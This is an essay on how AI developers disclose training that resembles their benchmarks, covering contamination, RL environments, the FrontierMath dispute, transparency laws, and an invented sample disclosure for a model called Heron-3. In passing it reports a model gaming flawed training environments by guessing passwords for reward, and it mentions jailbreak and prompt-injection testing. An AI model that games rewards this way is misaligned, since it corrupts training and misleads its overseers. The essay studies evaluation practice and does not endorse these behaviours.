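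The day before, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had reported, with some uncertainty, that the model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner considers the two statements compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects strongly to the card's conclusion because METR had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and hadn't seen the unredacted assessment.

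The critics have a point that the policy's wording applies the acceleration test to the pace of progress across models, so clearing one model doesn't settle whether the test has been met. But a best estimate of 1.9, with an interval that extends well below 2, doesn't prove that the pace had doubled.

Forecasts have a safety advantage over benchmark trends, which show acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place. A company that waits for the trend may therefore act too late. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards.

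But outsiders can't check a forecast by running a held-out test, so they have to take the basis for the decision largely on trust. The filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or date of the expected speed-up, and METR lists forecasts among the material it couldn't describe.

The announcement fits several motives. A company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose serious risks, and investors who believe in "closing the loop" may take the announcement as good news. A company that took its own policy seriously would also make such an announcement. A wish to avoid safety duties would not easily explain it alone, since Anthropic could have waited for clearer evidence.

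### Two opposite errors

Over-preparation makes a model look more capable than it is, and under-preparation makes it look less capable. Suppose a developer would require stronger safeguards for any model that could complete 60% of new research tasks. One model can complete 50%, but practice on similar tasks raises its test score to 70%, so the developer adds safeguards that it doesn't yet need. Another model can complete 70%, but a weak harness and a single attempt keep its score at 50%, so the developer releases it, or uses it internally, without the safeguards.

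The second mistake is usually worse, because too little security could allow a catastrophe, which would do more harm than spending money on unnecessary security. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore have good reason to prepare a model as thoroughly as they can. The table shows how the amount of preparation changes what a score means.

| Preparation | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Good evidence that the model lacks the ability | Weak evidence of general ability, since practice may explain it |
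| Poor | Weak evidence of safety, since better preparation might raise it | Good evidence that the model has the ability |

Over-preparing a model for a benchmark can be unsafe too, because it can lead the developer to overestimate the model. The developer may then trust it to review training code or check other models for sabotage, and the model may miss problems that a person would have caught. Inflated scores can also make the benchmark less useful as a warning. If everyone knows that developers train models on tasks like those in MLE-bench, a developer can dismiss a worrying result as the effect of that training, even when the ability is real.

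A developer could limit both errors by running the danger test twice. The first run would use the best harness, many attempts and as much practice as possible, to find the most the model can do on that test. The second would use an equally good harness but new tasks in an unfamiliar format, to find how much of that ability carries over. If the developer announced beforehand which of the two results would trigger safeguards, it would have less room to choose the more convenient one afterwards.

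## What do developers disclose about training that resembles their tests?

Readers need to know what a model was trained on to judge how much of its score comes from training on similar tasks. Leading developers publish long reports with their major models, and Anthropic's for Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. In these reports, developers often explain how a safety test relates to the model's training, but they explain much less about the tests of coding and research.

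### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos 5.1 in one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also says it deduplicated and filtered the data, but it names no RL environments or vendors there. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article about the earlier Mythos 5, lists that model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Mowshowitz found "no meaningful differences" between the training section of the newer Mythos 5.2 card and earlier ones.

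Anthropic is more open about environments where the model learned bad habits. Some of its computer-use environments started with a login screen but gave the model no password, so the model could earn reward by guessing common ones. Anthropic then audited all its computer-use environments and found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible. It withdrew those from future training until it could fix them. Anthropic says it missed the problem partly because it had checked the environments with older models that were too weak to find the tricks.

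Readers can use this to judge the quality of the environments, but not to learn which tests the environments resembled. Anthropic does address resemblance in its alignment assessment, which tests for behaviour such as lying and cheating. Except where marked, none of those tests use the same tools, prompts or detailed scenarios as the training. Anthropic also says that none of the 110 environments in one browser-security test appeared in the model's training.

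The entries for SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0 include no statement about training that resembles the tests. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports the number of trials, the standard error and the harness, which was its own product, Claude Code. It doesn't say whether the model also trained in Claude Code, although training and testing in the same harness can raise a score considerably.

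Anthropic acknowledges possible contamination on ArXivMath, a set of 49 problems drawn from the abstracts of mathematics papers posted in June 2026. The model's training data also runs to June 2026. Anthropic reports a score of 91.33% without tools and says it hasn't checked whether any of the abstracts were in the training data. The disclosure is candid, but checking for 49 abstracts seems like a small job for a company that already filters its data.

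Anthropic did more for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that model's card, Anthropic filtered test material out of the training data and had a Claude model compare each SWE-bench solution with the official one for signs of memorisation. This comparison can't detect whether the model was trained on similar problems.

OpenAI's disclosure has a similar gap. Its three-paragraph section on GPT-6 Astra's data and training mentions diverse datasets, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning, but it does not mention particular environments or overlap with tests.

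OpenAI gives more detail about its tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Automated attackers wrote the prompts, and half the prompts in each fixed test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. A second set of tests, with longer conversations, also used attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from the ones it used in training.

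OpenAI used its GPT-Red system to both train and test its model against prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material such as a web page. The model's success rate against these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Because OpenAI disclosed this, readers know that the 99.79% was measured on a kind of attack the model had trained on, and can give more weight to the tests OpenAI ran with an outside company, Gray Swan.

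Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and how one of the other tests related to training. So a developer can add this kind of information quickly.

Developers' disclosures may differ between safety and coding tests because people expect different evidence for each. Nobody would be impressed by a model that resists only the attacks it trained on, so a developer has to show that the resistance generalises. A score for ML engineering also needs evidence that the skill generalises, but customers and reporters rarely ask for it.

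### Who discloses more?

Disclosure also varies among other developers. Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025), now a generation old, names only broad kinds of RL material, such as problem-solving and theorem-proving data. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (2025), an older open-weight model, is more specific. Moonshot built programming environments from GitHub issues and proposed code changes, with runnable tests as graders. SWE-bench draws on the same kind of material, so an informed reader can see the resemblance.

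The fullest disclosures come from smaller research projects. Mehta and colleagues state that their two families of training tasks mirror the formats of SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. For each of their six benchmarks, they list the harness and how the test differs from the training. They also say that they ran no other benchmarks, chose the final version of the model in advance and did not tune settings on any benchmark. The weakest part of their disclosure is the check for overlap between the training and the benchmarks, which they report in one sentence without a method or a threshold.

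Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits from showing that training on its tasks improves performance on other tests. A company that sells models has less reason to draw attention to training on tasks that resemble its tests.

The table summarises what these documents disclose. "Silent" refers to the part of the document named in the cell.

| Document | Contamination and filtering | RL environments | Resemblance to reported tests |
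|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | Filtering in general terms; possible contamination on ArXivMath | Faults in some environments; training-data section silent | Stated for alignment tests and a browser-security test; entries for SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0 silent |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Filtering in general terms; training section silent on test overlap | Training section silent | Stated for jailbreak and prompt-injection tests; training section silent |
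| Mehta and colleagues | No overlap found with six benchmarks; method not given with the result | Number, authorship, format and graders of 1,700 tasks | Stated for all six benchmarks |
| *ML-AutoResearch* | Text comparison with two of three benchmarks | Process that generated 555 tasks | Interface shared with MLGym stated |

### Nine developers out of thirty

In *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (2024), Andy Zhang, Klyman and colleagues argued that anyone who publishes a score on a public test should also publish either the training data or statistics on how much of the test was in that data. Outsiders can't calculate these statistics when the training data is private.

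"Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap" examined 30 developers and found that only nine reported on overlap between their training and test data. Four of the nine had released their training data under open licences, so anyone could check it, and five had published their methods and results. Three more developers supplied information after the researchers contacted them, which suggests that some had not disclosed it because nobody had asked.

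The proposal covers only contamination in the narrow sense, meaning overlap between training data and test items. A developer could follow it, report zero overlap and still have trained its model on 5,000 competitions in MLE-bench's format. Disclosure about RL environments therefore needs to cover what kind of tasks the model practiced on, as well as whether they included test items.

### Who had the answers to FrontierMath?

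A developer can also gain an advantage from a test without training on it. This possibility was central to a dispute over FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement.

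It then emerged that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then at Epoch AI and later a founder of Mechanize, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI set out to withhold the solutions to 50 problems as an independent check.

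The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. That model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI's test may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise.

The promise also did not rule out other uses of the test. A developer that never trains on a test can still use it to choose between versions of a model or decide which training data to buy. Each such choice fits the model slightly more closely to the test. A useful disclosure would therefore cover how the developer used the test during development. Mehta and colleagues, for example, reported that they had tuned nothing on their benchmarks.

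On the launch page for its latest major model, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level. A score that high leaves little room for a large difference between the model's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI held and on any whose solutions Epoch AI withheld. Publishing the two scores separately would still be worthwhile, because it would take almost no effort.

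### Do transparency laws reach RL environments?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template for this summary, published in July 2025, applies to later stages of training as well as the first. It covers public datasets, data from third parties, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data.

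The dataset inside a Kaggle-style task would probably count as training content, but it is less clear that a grader or harness would. Even if they all counted, the template requires developers to report where the content came from, not which tests it resembles. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on their training and testing data and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. An official could use the documentation to compare the two kinds of data, but the public wouldn't see the result.

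One of two relevant California laws, AB 2013, has required developers since January 2026 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the developers bought or licensed the data. The law doesn't mention environments or graders. It also defines training to include testing and validation, so a developer could list its practice tasks and test sets together without distinguishing them.

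The other law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, concerns catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The summary may include a score on an AI research test, but the law doesn't require the developer to explain how it prepared the model for the test. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on safety plans and incidents.

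So these laws may lead a developer to reveal a dataset or a supplier, but none of them requires it to say whether its training resembles its tests, and that disclosure is voluntary for now.

### A specimen for an invented model

A useful disclosure could fit on one page. It would list the families of training environments and their sources, any tasks derived from a benchmark, and any harness or grader shared with a reported test. It would also give a similarity score, explain how the developer used the test during development, and report results on a fresh test.

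This example table describes an invented model, Heron-3. The control is a copy of the model trained with the same amount of RL but without the ML engineering environments.

| Item | Entry for Heron-3 |
|---|---|
| ML engineering environments | 1,400 Kaggle-style tasks, 300 paper replications, 600 failed training runs to repair |
| Sources | 1,500 tasks built in-house and 800 from two vendors; data from Kaggle's archive and private companies |
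| Derived from a benchmark | 40 tasks adapted from MLE-bench competitions outside the Lite set |
| Shared harness | All Kaggle-style tasks use MLE-bench's file layout and format checker |
| Shared grader | Paper replications use the same judge model as the reported PaperBench score |
| Closest text match | Highest cosine similarity to a test task 0.74; staff read all nine pairs above 0.70 and found no duplicates |
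| Use in development | Staff compared versions on MLE-bench Lite every week |
| Reported test | MLE-bench Lite, three runs: control 55%, Heron-3 70% |
| Fresh test | 200 private tasks in a new format and harness: control 41%, Heron-3 49% (95% confidence interval for the gain: 2 to 14 points) |

A reader learns much more from this than from the 70% alone. The environments raised the MLE-bench Lite score by 15 points and the fresh score by 8, so if the two tests are equally hard, about half the gain carried over to the fresh test. The weekly comparisons may also have inflated the 70%, because staff could keep whichever version happened to do well. A second judge needs to check the PaperBench score before anyone relies on it.

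The similarity score alone would be misleading. None of the nine closest pairs was a duplicate, yet 40 tasks came from MLE-bench, so the developer also needs to report where tasks came from.

The sample disclosure doesn't include any tasks, reward formulas or vendor names, or the amount of computing power used for each family. A developer could also leave out the exact counts and still tell readers most of what they need to know.

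Anthropic reports results on ProgramBench, in which an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild the source code. Mechanize has proposed training models on a very similar exercise, copying existing software from a specification. Readers need a page disclosing such training because a ProgramBench score means something different if the model has done this kind of task thousands of times than if it has never done it.

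### Trade secrets, contracts and imitators

Developers have reasons to object to disclosure, some better than others. The mix of training environments may be among a developer's most valuable secrets, since it reflects expensive experiments on what works. In December 2025, the AI company xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

That is a good reason not to publish a full list of tasks, but a weak reason not to say that some of them share a harness with Terminal-Bench. Anthropic has already revealed to its competitors that about half of its computer-use environments had exploitable faults, which seems at least as sensitive.

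Contracts with vendors are a more practical obstacle. Anthropic left two outside testing partners' observations about Mythos 5.1 out of the card because describing them required the partners' approval, and a vendor might likewise refuse to let a buyer describe its tasks. But the specimen gives only the number of tasks that came from vendors. A developer could negotiate the right to publish that number in future contracts, and large buyers should have the bargaining power to get it.

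A published page might also show competitors that repairing failed training runs is worth practising, though they could probably have guessed. I worry more about vendors treating the similarity threshold as a target. If developers reported only pairs above 0.70, a vendor could reword its tasks until they scored 0.69. Records of where each task came from are harder to game this way, and a developer could also keep its exact threshold private.

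### How much would it cost?

Comparing the texts takes little effort, and most of the work is reading the matches. If a developer has 100,000 tasks, 1% of them resemble a test closely enough to need checking, and each check takes ten minutes, the checking would take about 167 hours, or a month's work for one person.

New results take more time and work to produce. Running both Heron-3 and its control for 12 hours on each of the 200 private tasks would take 4,800 machine-hours, or two days on 100 machines. Someone would also have to write the tasks and replace them once they became familiar.

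The control is probably the most expensive part because it requires a second RL run. Surge AI's run was small by the standards of a leading developer, but it still involved about 13,800 attempts (108 rounds of 128). A developer could avoid most of this cost by using as the control a copy of the model saved just before the ML engineering environments entered training. The comparison would be less clean because the later model would also have had more training overall, but it would be far better than having no control.

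### Can anyone check the claims?

Outsiders couldn't verify most of the specimen page. A careless or dishonest developer could report no derived tasks, and readers couldn't tell its page from an accurate one. This kind of disclosure might do harm by giving readers false confidence.

A specific false statement is riskier than a vague one, because a former employee or a vendor could contradict it. California's frontier law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might cover a misleading account of a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of its task list, a short code computed from the list that would no longer match if anyone edited it. An auditor could then confirm months later that the list was the original.

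Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to many of the company's internal discussions and asked it to check a draft of the alignment assessment against them. The model judged the draft accurate, with some reservations about what Anthropic had left out. An AI reviewer could check a training disclosure against the task files in the same way, and it could read far more of them than a person could. But a review by the developer's own model, following the developer's instructions, is weak evidence for anyone who doubts the developer.

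### What embedded assessors could see

Confidential review by outside assessors addresses more of the objections, because the assessors can read the tasks without publishing them and the public gets an independent judgement instead of having to rely on the developer's own account.

Both companies have recently agreed to this kind of review. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

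It isn't settled whether this access covers training environments. Employee-like access could in principle include them, since employees build and audit them. At OpenAI, it depends on the scope agreed with each assessor. Even where assessors are allowed to see the environments, neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will compare the training tasks with the tests.

The right to redact could keep important evidence from the public. When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An assessor could reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer in advance on what it will publish, such as the number of tasks derived from a benchmark and the gain on a fresh test, neither of which would help a competitor much.

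Assessors could also write the fresh test themselves. Having seen the training environments, they would know which formats and harnesses to avoid, while an outsider could only guess. They would have to keep the new tasks secret from the developer until the final run, which may be awkward for people working in its offices.

The number of tasks also makes them hard to check. If an assessor read 300 tasks chosen at random from 100,000 and found none derived from a test, up to about 1% of the full set could still be derived from one, at 95% confidence. That is 1,000 tasks, enough to practise each of MLE-bench's 75 competitions 13 times. Assessors would therefore need to search the full set by program and read the closest matches, which would require the task files and records of where each task came from.
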